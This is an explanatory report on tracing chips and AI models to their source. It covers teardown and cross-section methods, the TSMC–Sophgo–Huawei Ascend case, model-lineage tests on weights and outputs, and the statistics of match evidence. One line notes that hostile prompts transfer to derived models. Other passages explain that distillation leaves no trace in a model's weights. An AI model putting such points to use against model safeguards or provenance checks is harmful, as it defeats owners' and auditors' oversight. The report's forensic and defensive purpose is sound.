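# Tracing chips and AI models to their source: forensic methods, their reliability and their use in enforcement

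## What it means to attribute a chip or a model to its source

Attributing a chip or an AI model means linking it to the party that ordered, made or trained it. Investigators usually start with the object, such as a processor found in a product whose maker is barred from buying it, or a model that closely resembles another company's, and work back towards a name. In the best-known chip case, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, a chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. Huawei is on a US trade list that restricts its access to goods made with US technology. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that Sophgo denied any link to Huawei.

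Officials who enforce export controls ask such questions because someone may have broken the law, and developers because someone may have taken their work. Buyers may ask them too. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the example of a company that pays an outside vendor to adapt a model and then wants to check which model the vendor started from. The answer matters for security because hostile prompts that work on one model tend to work on models derived from it.

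### The path of a chip

Engineers design a chip by deciding what it must do, planning its architecture and checking the result on a test bench. They finish with a file that describes the pattern of every layer. A mask shop uses that file to make photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one step of manufacture. The foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs) then uses light to transfer the patterns onto silicon wafers. Workers cut the wafers into dies, the single pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, and test and package them for distribution, as the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Making Semiconductors Brochure* (2018) describes. The chip is then sold, often resold once or twice, and installed in the server or phone where somebody finds it.

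Few companies design, make and package their own chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (2023), foundries own more than 80% of the world's capacity for making logic chips, which include processors, and many leading design firms have no factories. Because one firm may design a chip, another make it, a third package it and a fourth use it, there is much more to trace than if a single company did everything.

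A chip's design leaves a permanent trace in the layout of the die, which a laboratory can photograph after opening the package. The foundry's process leaves dimensions and materials that differ from those of its competitors. Neither trace reliably identifies the customer, so investigators also need order records showing who sent the design file, who paid for the masks and where the packaged chips went. Foundries have begun to collect more of this information. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC's November 2026 guidance, as described to Reuters by two people familiar with it, calls for closer scrutiny of a customer's operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries abroad, and take place while the foundry can still decline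 the work.

### The path of a model

A developer trains a language model from scratch by running an enormous body of text through a network and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer then either publishes the weights on a platform such as Hugging Face or keeps them private and sells access through an online service. Anyone can download published weights and build on them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained them further, merged them with others, or stored them at lower precision to save space. Using the same architecture or code does not make a model derived.

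When deploying a model, the operator often adds standing instructions or a set of documents for it to consult. These change what users see but not the model's weights.

Model families grow quickly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analyzes 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, shows one IBM base model with 146 derivatives. By 23 November 2026 the site listed about 3.27 million models, according to *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026), a paper on using weights alone to measure a model's descent.

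A model's weights carry the most durable trace of its source, because further training usually changes them only a little. Its answers are a weaker trace, but outsiders can see them. Documentation is patchy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the field for naming a parent model is optional and unverified, and cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used the descriptions of derived models, without the structured parent field, and identified the correct base model in 54% of 2,055 test cases. The parents that uploaders do name seem mostly correct. When Ritch compared 101 stated parents with the weights, two clearly disagreed, and a few other models were much closer to a model other than their listed parent. Ritch had assembled that collection, so the rate may not hold across the site.

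One way to derive a model from another is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one without copying its weights. The two models share behaviour, but the new model's weights carry no trace of the original. Bin Adil and Aamir treat this as a limit of every method that works from weights. An examiner who suspects distillation can use only outputs and documents as evidence.

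### Match, attribution and responsibility

"This is company X's chip" can mean at least three things: that the chip matches a reference, such as a die X is known to have designed; that X ordered this chip or, in the case of a model, trained it; or that X is responsible for where the chip or model ended up. People infer responsibility from a match without noticing, and much of the argument in real disputes is about whether that inference is justified.

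Forensic scientists faced the same problem with blood and footprints. In the 1990s, a team at the Forensic Science Service of England and Wales formalised a way to reason about it by sorting the propositions in a case into levels. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach. Source propositions concern where the material came from, activity propositions concern what somebody did, and offence propositions concern whether what they did was the crime. A match between two dies or two sets of weights is evidence about the source. Whether a firm placed the order or ran the training is a question about activity, and whether it is responsible for breaching export law or a licence is a question about the offence.

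The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, a guide for lawyers and expert witnesses, uses an invented case to show that evidence can be strong at one level and weak at another. Two masked men rob a couple at home, and one ties the woman's wrists with a pair of tights she wore to a pub the evening before. DNA on the tights matches a suspect, who says he brushed against a woman's legs on the pub stairs that evening. The victim confirms that some man did. The match may be a billion to one as evidence of whose DNA it is, but alone it hardly helps to decide whether he tied her wrists, because his DNA would be expected on the tights under either account. To distinguish the two accounts, the laboratory would have to look at how much DNA there was and where on the fabric it lay.

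Weights raise the same difficulty. A comparison can show that a product descends from a published base model, but not whether the company selling it adapted the base model itself, hired someone to do it, or downloaded a stranger's adaptation. The comparison may not even show the direction of descent. Ritch's measure ignores direction, so a close score between two models is consistent with either descending from the other, or with both descending from a third. Investigators need release dates and training records to tell which.

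Attributing a chip to a source tends not to settle who is responsible. A foundry's books can show beyond doubt which firm placed an order. But if that firm was a front company, ordering in its own name for a hidden customer, the attribution is correct and investigators still have not found the party they were looking for. What the firm knew about its customer is a separate question. Hicks and colleagues observe that biological results give no information about intent or consent, and photographs of a die surely don't either.

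Still, Hicks and colleagues warn against treating the lines between the levels as rigid. Sometimes a source-level finding nearly settles the case. Their example is a large pool of fresh blood at a burglar's point of entry that turns out to come from a suspect who says he has never been in the building. The counterpart for models would be finding a developer's unpublished weights inside a stranger's product, since the match alone would leave few innocent explanations. If the developer had released the same weights publicly on Hugging Face, the match would show where the product's model came from but very little about wrongdoing.

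### Fingerprints, watermarks and records

The evidence comes in three forms. A fingerprint is a trait the object has anyway, such as the layout of a die or a statistical pattern in a model's weights. A watermark is a mark the owner deliberately puts into a design, a model or its outputs to recognise it later. A record is something a person or a company wrote about the object, such as an order, an invoice, a shipping document or the description on a model's web page.

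Research on models does not consistently distinguish fingerprinting from watermarking. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which the owner trains a model to give a set response to a special trigger. One group of researchers published it as fingerprinting and another as watermarking. It is a watermark because the owner plants the response. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for checking whether one model derives from another, also classifies such techniques as watermarking.

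The choice of word matters because the three forms fail for different reasons. A fingerprint is useless without both a reference to compare it with and a set of unrelated objects to show how much resemblance is normal. A watermark has to be planned in advance, and Shao and colleagues note that an owner cannot add one to a model that has already been released. A record's reliability depends on who wrote it.

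How much an examiner can do also depends on access. With weight ("white-box") access, the examiner can read the model's weights. With output ("black-box") access, the examiner can only send the model questions and read the answers, which is the usual position when a suspect model runs behind a paid service. Some services give intermediate access, for example by also returning the probability of each word. Weight tests miss distillation, while output tests detect it but, as Ritch points out, cannot distinguish mimicry from descent. In Ritch's measurements, output tests made separately trained models from the same laboratory look more alike than models from different laboratories.

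### How much a match is worth

A test for copying normally produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that score counts as a match. The true positive rate is the share of related objects counted as matches, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated objects counted as matches. A laxer threshold raises both, so researchers commonly fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, and report the resulting true positive rate.

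Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a match. More generally, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if the rival proposition is true. It says how strongly the finding should move an opinion, and Bayes' rule says from where to where:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the proposition is true before anyone runs the test, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

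Suppose a test catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. If one suspect in ten is a copy, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A match raises them to 90 to 9, so the chance that the match is right is 90 out of 99, or about 91%. If only one suspect in a hundred is a copy, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A match on the same test raises them to 90 to 99, so the chance that it is right is only about 48%.

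| Share of suspects that are copies | Copies flagged, per 10,000 suspects | Unrelated models flagged, per 10,000 suspects | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Inferring from a 1% false positive rate that a flagged model is 99% certain to be a copy is a mistake that Hicks and colleagues call the fallacy of the transposed conditional. They illustrate it with a doping case in which the DNA in a urine sample resembled the athlete's but was not hers, and the laboratory reported a probability of 99.9999999% that it came from her sister. Her lawyer replied that she did not have a sister, though she did have a half-sister. They argue that the laboratory should report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to whoever decides the case, since that person has the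 rest of the evidence.

So the prior depends on how the suspect was found. A model reported by a former employee starts from quite different odds than one found in a sweep. Ritch counted 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face, and a sweep of all of them at a 1% false positive rate would flag about 4,400 unrelated models. Shao and colleagues add that people may pick out a suspect because it resembles the original in performance or size. An output test also measures resemblance in behaviour, so it partly repeats the evidence used to choose such a suspect, and the false positive rate among suspects chosen this way is probably higher than the published rate.

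The published error rates are also uncertain. Ritch tabulates six tests that read weights or internal activity, all run on the same 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. At a 1% false positive rate, their true positive rates range from 30% to 100%, and HuRef, at 87%, is close to the worked example. But a single false alarm among 90 pairs would be a rate of 1.1%, so a 1% rate here means there were no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 90 pairs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. At 3%, the likelihood ratio in the worked example would drop from 90 to 30. A match would then be right 77% of the time when one suspect in ten is a copy, and 23% of the time when one in a hundred is.

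How well a test performs also depends on which models count as unrelated. In a larger comparison, Ritch first counted only models from different laboratories as unrelated, then added separately trained models from the same laboratory. With the false positive rate held at 1%, the share of true parent-child pairs detected fell from 98.8% to 94.0% for Ritch's weight test and from 66.3% to 61.5% for PhyloLM, an output test.

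Wording can hide all of this. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error their tool could make, so they let it report at most that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from a given model. The Royal Statistical Society's guide cautions about "consistent with" because a finding can be consistent with both the accusation and the denial. The phrase is more informative here because the tool prints, next to each score, the scores that unrelated models get.

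An examiner with several findings can multiply their likelihood ratios if the findings are independent. In the guide's example, a shoe carries blood matching the victim's (a ratio of 1,000) and its sole matches a mark on the victim's face (a ratio of 50), which together give 50,000. Two comparisons of the same weights are not independent, because the same error may well affect both, and multiplying 90 by 90 would count much of the same evidence twice. A download log or an invoice comes from a separate source, so the examiner can multiply by its ratio.

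## Laboratory inspection of chips

Companies mostly pay for chip teardowns to understand a competitor's product or to show that it infringes a patent, but the same methods can help an investigator work out where a chip came from. Engineers read the markings on the package, open it and photograph the die, then cut through the die and measure its layers, usually under an electron microscope. If a case warrants the expense, they also photograph the circuit in detail and compare it with a known design. This work may show what the product is, whose design it resembles and which process produced it, but not who paid for it, because that has no effect on the silicon.

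*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) is one of the fullest public accounts of a chip inspection. It describes how SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a new teardown laboratory in Oregon, took apart the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. For comparison, the firm also cut up the Helio G99, which TSMC makes on its N6 process for use in cheap phones.

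### Package and markings

In the Kirin 9030 the memory sits in its own package on top of the processor, so one stack holds chips from more than one company. Ahmad and Wagner identified the memory in one phone as Samsung's part K4L2E165YD, and from that they knew which generation of Samsung's process had produced it. Another phone's memory carried the code CXDD7JEDM, from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT, on a package dating from the 45th week of 2025. As a physical check on this memory, they estimated the die size from X-ray scans and found it consistent with the storage density of CXMT's known process, about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre.

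A laboratory can test whether the product, maker and date marked on a chip's package are correct, which is useful because anyone can print a false code. Counterfeiters usually hide where a chip was made, according to *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019), a study of using machine learning to identify the origin of memory chips. Even a genuine code leads only to the manufacturer, although the customer may have bought the chip from a distributor.

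### The exposed die

Technicians reach the die by dissolving a plastic package with acid or milling off a metal lid, according to *From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse engineering chips. Some dies carry lettering. The Samsung memory in the Kirin 9030, for example, is marked SEC, for Samsung Electronics. This lettering is better evidence than ink on a package because it is part of the pattern the factory built into the chip, so a forger cannot simply reprint it.

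A photograph of the whole die is even more useful, because processor cores, graphics units and memory arrays look different enough for engineers to outline and measure each block. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with its predecessor, the Kirin 9020. Both dies measure about 140 square millimetres and have the same families of processor, graphics and AI cores, but the 9030 has four medium-sized processor cores instead of three, and six graphics units instead of four. The medium core's architecture barely changed, though the core shrank by about 22%. Two unrelated teams would be unlikely to produce designs with so much detail in common, so the photographs are good evidence that both chips belong to one design family.

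A matching block is weaker evidence of who designed a chip than a matching die. The Helio G99 contains Arm's Cortex-A55 processor core, which Arm licenses to many chip companies, so an examiner who found that core in an unknown die would learn little about who designed the rest. Even a match between whole dies does not show who ordered the chip from the foundry, as in the Sophgo case, because a foundry makes the same die whoever sends it the design file.

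### Cross-sections and the manufacturing process

Foundries name their processes in nanometres, but EAG (2020), a materials-testing company, points out that the names do not correspond to any distance measurable on the chip. Engineers therefore have to identify a process from its actual dimensions. They cut a very thin vertical slice from the die and image it with a transmission electron microscope, which passes a beam of electrons through the sample. The slice contains the transistors at the bottom and the layers of copper wiring above them. The main measurement is the pitch of each layer, the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next.

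These distances form a recognisable set because a foundry largely fixes them for all its customers. It gives designers rules for how close together lines may lie in each layer, along with ready-made logic cells that obey the rules. The foundry's machines determine what it can print. Export controls keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print very fine lines in one pass, out of China, so the Chinese foundry SMIC prints coarser lines and multiplies them. It coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two narrower lines in its place. Repeating the process turns those two lines into four. Fins are the upright ridges of silicon that carry current in modern transistors. Ahmad and Wagner inferred from their spacing that SMIC starts with lines 128 nm apart and ends with fins 128 / 4 = 32 nm apart.

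Pitch multiplication also leaves traces in the chip. In the Kirin 9030's lowest wiring layer, called M0, the pitch is 32.5 nm and the wires alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, which is consistent with two rounds of multiplication. The same layer on TSMC's N6 has a pitch of about 40 nm, which a single round can produce. SMIC's M0 trenches also narrow towards the bottom, where images show a bright foot of lining material.

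The table gives the dimensions in nanometres for the Kirin 9030, for SMIC's previous process (N+2) and for TSMC's N6. Most of the N+2 figures follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

| Dimension | Kirin 9030 (SMIC N+3) | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of transistor gates | 57 | 63 | 57 |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 228 | 252 | 240 |
| M0 wiring pitch | 32.5 | 40 | 40 |
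| M1 wiring pitch | 38 | 42 | 57 |
| M2 wiring pitch | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| M3 wiring pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |

No single row is enough to identify the process, because N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, and N+2 and N6 have the same M0 pitch. Together, the rows easily separate all three processes. The M1 row is especially useful because both SMIC processes fit three M1 wires into the space of two gates, while N6 has one wire per gate.

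Wiring in the upper layers depends more on the designer. Ahmad and Wagner found fairly fine wiring in the Kirin 9030 as far as the eleventh layer above M0, while the Helio G99 switches to very coarse wiring by the ninth. They attribute such differences to the needs of each design, and note that two phone processors made on the same process can differ just as much. An examiner trying to identify the process should therefore rely on the bottom layers.

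Ahmad and Wagner took their measurements from a handful of cuts and advise readers to treat the absolute sizes of the smallest features as approximate. On the Helio G99 they measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nm where they expected 40 nm, probably because the wires were sparse at that spot. An error of 3 nm is too small to explain the 19 nm difference between the two M1 pitches, but it could easily create or hide a difference in M2 pitch.

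Engineers can also misjudge where they have cut. One slice that SemiAnalysis had aimed at the graphics unit showed rows of three and five fins, which at first looked like an unusual type of logic cell. The engineers then mapped the slice's chemical elements using the X-rays it gave off under the electron beam, and realised that they had cut into a neighbouring memory block.

### From a process to a foundry

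Observers had been debating whether Huawei's new chip was made on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by TechInsights, an Ottawa company that sells teardown reports, attributes the chip to SMIC's N+3 process on the basis of its structure and dimensions. SemiAnalysis published the same result six months later, but this was not a blind check because TechInsights' answer was already public.

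When a process is new, a laboratory has no accepted specimen to match against. The resemblance to SMIC's N+2 process helps, since the M3 pitch and the ratio of M1 wires to gates are unchanged, although TSMC, Intel and Samsung have all used the same ratio on some of their processes. Much of the confidence in the attribution must come from what was already known. Huawei lost access to TSMC in late 2020, and SMIC had made Huawei's flagship phone processors since 2023, so SMIC was the likely manufacturer before anyone opened the chip. Attributing a chip of unknown ownership would depend more on the measurements.

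Different manufacturers can also use the same process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. Once Hua Hong ships chips made on those processes, dimensions that now indicate SMIC will indicate either company, unless laboratories can find smaller differences between the two companies' chips.

The dimensions also do not show which machine printed a layer. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish one round of line multiplication from two, but they did not assign any layer to EUV from their cross-sections. An official would need other evidence to determine whether a foundry had used a restricted machine.

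Nobody seems to have published a measured error rate for identifying a chip's foundry from images. In *Boundary Enhanced Semantic Segmentation for High Resolution Electron Microscope Images* (2022), Pollach, Schiegg and colleagues took a preliminary step by training a neural network to label the structures in cross-sections so that software could measure the distances between them. They had only 40 labelled images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their best network's labels and the human ones averaged 0.42 across the types of structure. Purice, Ludwig and Lenz went further and grouped the extracted measurements into what they call a technology fingerprint.

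Researchers have had more success with electrical measurements. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022) describes a method by Ahmadi and colleagues that distinguishes chips from different factories by electrical tests on the wafer, without knowledge of the design. Outside investigators can rarely use it because, as *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* observes, such methods depend on test data that fabrication and packaging plants usually keep private.

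### Comparing a chip with its design file

Checking an entire circuit against its design is the most laborious step, and the only one for which researchers have published proper error counts. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an inspector could spot a malicious change made between the completed design and the finished chip. It used four real chips from successive process generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nm), with about 3.4 million logic and filler cells in total. Altering finished silicon would have been impractical, so a red team altered the design files instead, adding four cells to each file and replacing six at random positions. A blue team then had to find where the chips and files differed.

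The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back until it reached the bottom layer of the circuit, then photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together, aligned them with the design file and cut out an image of every cell. To find added cells, it searched for vias (vertical connections, which appear as bright dots) in places where the file had only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each image with a reference image of the cell type specified in the file.

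Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, repeated the search for replaced cells on the same images. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and built a reference for each cell type from 50 examples, where the original team had used one. They then checked whether any other cell type fitted the image better than the one in the file.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found (Puschner and colleagues) | Replaced cells found (Dorschel and colleagues) |
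|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4, no false alarms | 6 of 6, 136 false alarms | 6 of 6, 30 false alarms |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4, no false alarms | 6 of 6, 6 false alarms | 6 of 6, over 5,000 false alarms |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4, 4 false alarms | 6 of 6, 11 false alarms | 6 of 6, 16 false alarms |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4, 17 false alarms | 3 of 6, 343 false alarms | 6 of 6, 91 false alarms |

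In the original test, the only misses came at 28 nm. The software wrongly flagged only about one cell in 4,000 there, but just 7 of the 367 cells it flagged were real changes, and a person has to check the rest. Dust and debris on the samples caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips.

The newer method missed none of the six cases, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be nearly 40%. It also did badly on the 65 nm chip, where it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues write in their introduction that they reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two, at 90 and 28 nm, and a small increase at 40 nm.

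Random replacements are also easier to detect than swaps between cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. They found pairs with identical via patterns at 90, 40 and 28 nm, and nearly identical ones at 65 nm. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the most of any chip. They conclude that the similarity comes mostly from the cell designs, so sharper images of the same kind would not help much. Imaging that also reveals the chemical doping of the silicon might distinguish some of the pairs, but it would cost much more.

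The red team changed about one cell in 85,000. Investigators usually want to know whether two whole dies share a design, which is much easier to determine. Hundreds of thousands of cells would have to match for two unrelated designs to pass as one, so a false match between complete dies seems very unlikely, although the experiment did not measure this. The errors matter more when somebody claims that a chip is a modified copy of another, or that two chips share a few small blocks.

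In the test, the blue team also had the design file, which an investigator rarely has. A foundry has its customers' files, but an outside laboratory normally has to compare the chip with another chip.

### Specimens, reference libraries and paywalls

Inspection at this level destroys the chip. Steffen Becker, who co-wrote the four-chip study, said in an interview with the trade fair COMPAMED that the method is worth its cost only when there is already a concrete suspicion. Dorschel and colleagues describe the non-destructive alternatives as limited, because X-ray imaging fine enough to show the circuit has so far needed a particle accelerator as its source, and infrared imaging has too little resolution. Karadağ and colleagues note that destructive analysis may need several samples of the same chip, since a mistake in preparing one cannot be undone.

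Laboratories examine few specimens and generalise from them. This is safer for a processor's layout, which should be the same in all copies made from the same masks, than for the parts around the processor, which can vary. When SemiAnalysis bought the 16-gigabyte version of Huawei's phone, it found Samsung memory in some units and CXMT memory in others, so a laboratory with a single unit would have missed one of the suppliers.

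Imaging time also limits how much of each specimen a laboratory can examine. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of one layer of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, one layer of a die the size of the Kirin 9030 would take one microscope about seven months, and probably longer because its features are finer. A process analysis therefore relies on a few well-chosen cuts. The SemiAnalysis pictures of standard cells are each about half a micrometre wide.

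Published research also lags behind the chips that investigators now care about. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on reverse engineering chips with fin-shaped transistors, the type in the Kirin 9030, and none on its successor. The error counts above go only as far as 28 nm chips, which predate fin-shaped transistors. Commercial laboratories can clearly cut and measure newer chips, but outsiders have no comparable test of how often those laboratories are wrong.

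Their conclusions depend on reference collections that other people cannot easily consult. *Silicon Chip Teardown to the Atomic Scale* describes how Chipworks, an older teardown company, obtained parts from the leading manufacturers as new technologies entered production and analysed their structure and composition. Such a collection takes years to build. SemiAnalysis, a newcomer, had no teardown of its own for the predecessor chip, the Kirin 9020, so it used a die photograph from a source it credits as Kurnal. Academic researchers seldom publish real chip images, which Karadağ and colleagues attribute largely to legal and intellectual property constraints. Puschner and colleagues did release their pictures and altered files, as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, which made the 2026 re-analysis possible.

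Most commercial teardown reports have to be bought. TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of Huawei's Ascend 910C and released them to early-access subscribers. SemiAnalysis published its main Kirin 9030 measurements but kept its analysis of the manufacturing steps for paying readers. It also used the report to advertise the new laboratory and criticise TechInsights, its main competitor. Neither firm gains from a wrong identification, and here the two agree. Still, unless a court or regulator obtains the underlying images, outsiders have to take much of the work on trust.

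## The Huawei Ascend processor and the Sophgo order

Few public investigations have traced a die in a finished product to the firm that ordered it. The best documented concerns the Ascend 910B, an AI processor from Huawei. TSMC made its predecessor, the 2019 Ascend 910, but had to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US restrictions. According to heise online's *Surprise*, Huawei has reportedly sold systems containing the 910B to Chinese cloud companies such as Baidu since 2022, but it denies ever launching the chip and has published no documentation for it. Anyone trying to identify the manufacturer therefore had to start from the chip itself.

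The case against Sophgo links the die to the foundry that made it and to a particular order, that order to Sophgo, and Sophgo to Huawei. The evidence for the later links is weaker.

### The mistaken attribution to SMIC

Observers at first thought SMIC had made the 910B. This was plausible because TSMC could no longer serve Huawei, SMIC had its own 7 nm process, and TechInsights had already identified SMIC as the maker of Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor.

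Photographs of the die seemed to fit this view. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, Anton Shilov compared pictures of both processors' main dies, posted by a user called Kurnalsalts. The original 910's die measures 14.6 by 31.25 mm (456 mm²) and has 32 AI cores, while the 910B's measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm (666 mm²) and appears to have 25. Shilov reasoned that a die 46% larger with fewer cores probably came from a foundry that packs transistors less densely, which would not be surprising for SMIC. He thought it unlikely that Huawei's designers had instead made the cores much bigger and settled for fewer of them.

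The area of a die depends on both the design and the process, and a photograph of the whole die cannot separate the two. Kurnalsalts believed that the 910B had a new type of core, which was already a reason to doubt that the design had stayed the same. A large die was therefore not much more probable if SMIC had made the chip than if TSMC had. In Bayesian terms, the photographs had a likelihood ratio not far from 1 and should have changed opinions little. Readers who took them as confirmation were mostly relying on what they already believed.

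The same starting assumption, that SMIC makes Huawei's chips, was right for the Kirin 9030 but wrong for the 910B, because it did not allow for someone else ordering from TSMC on Huawei's behalf.

### From the die to TSMC

TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its processor to study the structure. The processor consists of a main die that does the AI computing, several stacks of memory, and a slab of silicon that connects them. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reports that TechInsights attributed the main die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7 nm process for high clock speeds. The analysts thought the packaging was probably a Chinese copy of a TSMC method.

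The laboratory was well placed to tell the two foundries apart because it had already analysed SMIC's process in the Kirin 9000S and the original Ascend 910, which TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* of July 2024 attributes to TSMC's N7+ process. It had no such chips to compare with the Kirin 9030, whose process was new.

Outsiders have not seen the measurements. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on 22 October 2024, citing people who asked for anonymity because the teardown report was not public. They said TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" device, which could mean only one.

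At that point heise online saw three possible explanations. Huawei might have been using dies it had stockpiled before the ban, TSMC might still have been making them (directly or through another company), or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. The stockpile was a serious possibility, since in late 2023 Huawei had released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with processors that TSMC made in 2020. Die dimensions do not show the year of manufacture, so the teardown could not rule out old stock. If SMIC had copied the process closely enough to mislead the laboratory, the attribution to TSMC would have been wrong.

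TSMC's own statements have since made both of these unlikely. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC disclosed that in October 2024 it had warned the US and Taiwanese authorities that one customer's chip might have reached a restricted company or gone into one of that company's products. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the Ascend 910C, the next processor in the series, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied, according to Notebookcheck, that this was the die TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology". TSMC had good reason to deny making the die, but it disputed the die's age instead. The link from die to foundry is therefore the strongest in the case and no longer depends on trusting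 an unpublished teardown.

### From the die to an order

TechInsights could tell that TSMC had made the die, but not for which customer. Only TSMC held the design files and order records of all its customers, so only it could search them for a match. No public source describes how TSMC made the comparison.

Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) carried an AFP report in which an anonymous Taiwanese official said TSMC discovered on 11 October 2024 that chips for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. According to the official, TSMC stopped shipping to that customer and notified both governments. Taiwan's economic ministry confirmed on the record that TSMC had reported the incident and that shipments had stopped on 11 October. The ministry described the customer as an old client from before the 2020 restrictions and said TSMC had not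 told it the customer's name.

Published accounts disagree about who noticed the problem first. The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that TechInsights had informed TSMC before publishing its findings. DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reported that TSMC had alerted the US after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reported that Huawei had tried to order the 910B through a proxy and that TSMC had detected and refused the order.

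These accounts may be garbled versions of one event or accurate descriptions of two events. A refused order cannot fully explain what happened, because TSMC's annual report concerns a chip that the company did make. The difference matters for judging how well foundries can police themselves. If the teardown came first, which seems more likely for the dies that reached Huawei, then TSMC had been making them without noticing the problem until an outside laboratory bought a card and opened it.

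The news site heise online argued that nobody can order a chip without TSMC realising what it is producing, and that the 910B would have to be an extensive redesign to escape comparison with the 910. It may well have been one, since it has a larger die, fewer cores and apparently a new core type. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, is quoted in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report. He said that the design was plainly for AI, so TSMC should not have made it for any company with headquarters in China, whether or not it recognised Huawei's work.

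In its annual report for 2025, TSMC repeats its disclosure about the diverted chip and adds that export controls often depend on chip features that foundries may be unable to verify independently. The US government has moved closer to Heim's view. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), foundries can no longer rely on the specifications that customers give them under a rule from November 2026.

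### From the order to Sophgo

TSMC's annual reports refer only to "its customer", and the name Sophgo comes from press reports. Reuters and The Information reported in October 2024 that Sophgo had ordered the chips, citing sources that heise online describes as people in manufacturing and government circles. Six months later, sources who also asked for anonymity told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that the chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B.

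Even so, the link is fairly strong. Several reporters were told the same thing, although some may have spoken to the same people. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that TSMC cut off Sophgo, which fits the official account of a halt in supply to one customer. Sophgo investigated internally and sent TSMC a detailed report. It disputed any connection with Huawei, but the published parts of its statement do not deny that TSMC made chips for it.

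A court would probably want the order, the design file that came with it and a technical comparison between that file and the die. TSMC presumably has all three and says it has been answering the authorities' requests for documents, but none of this material seems to be public.

### From Sophgo to Huawei

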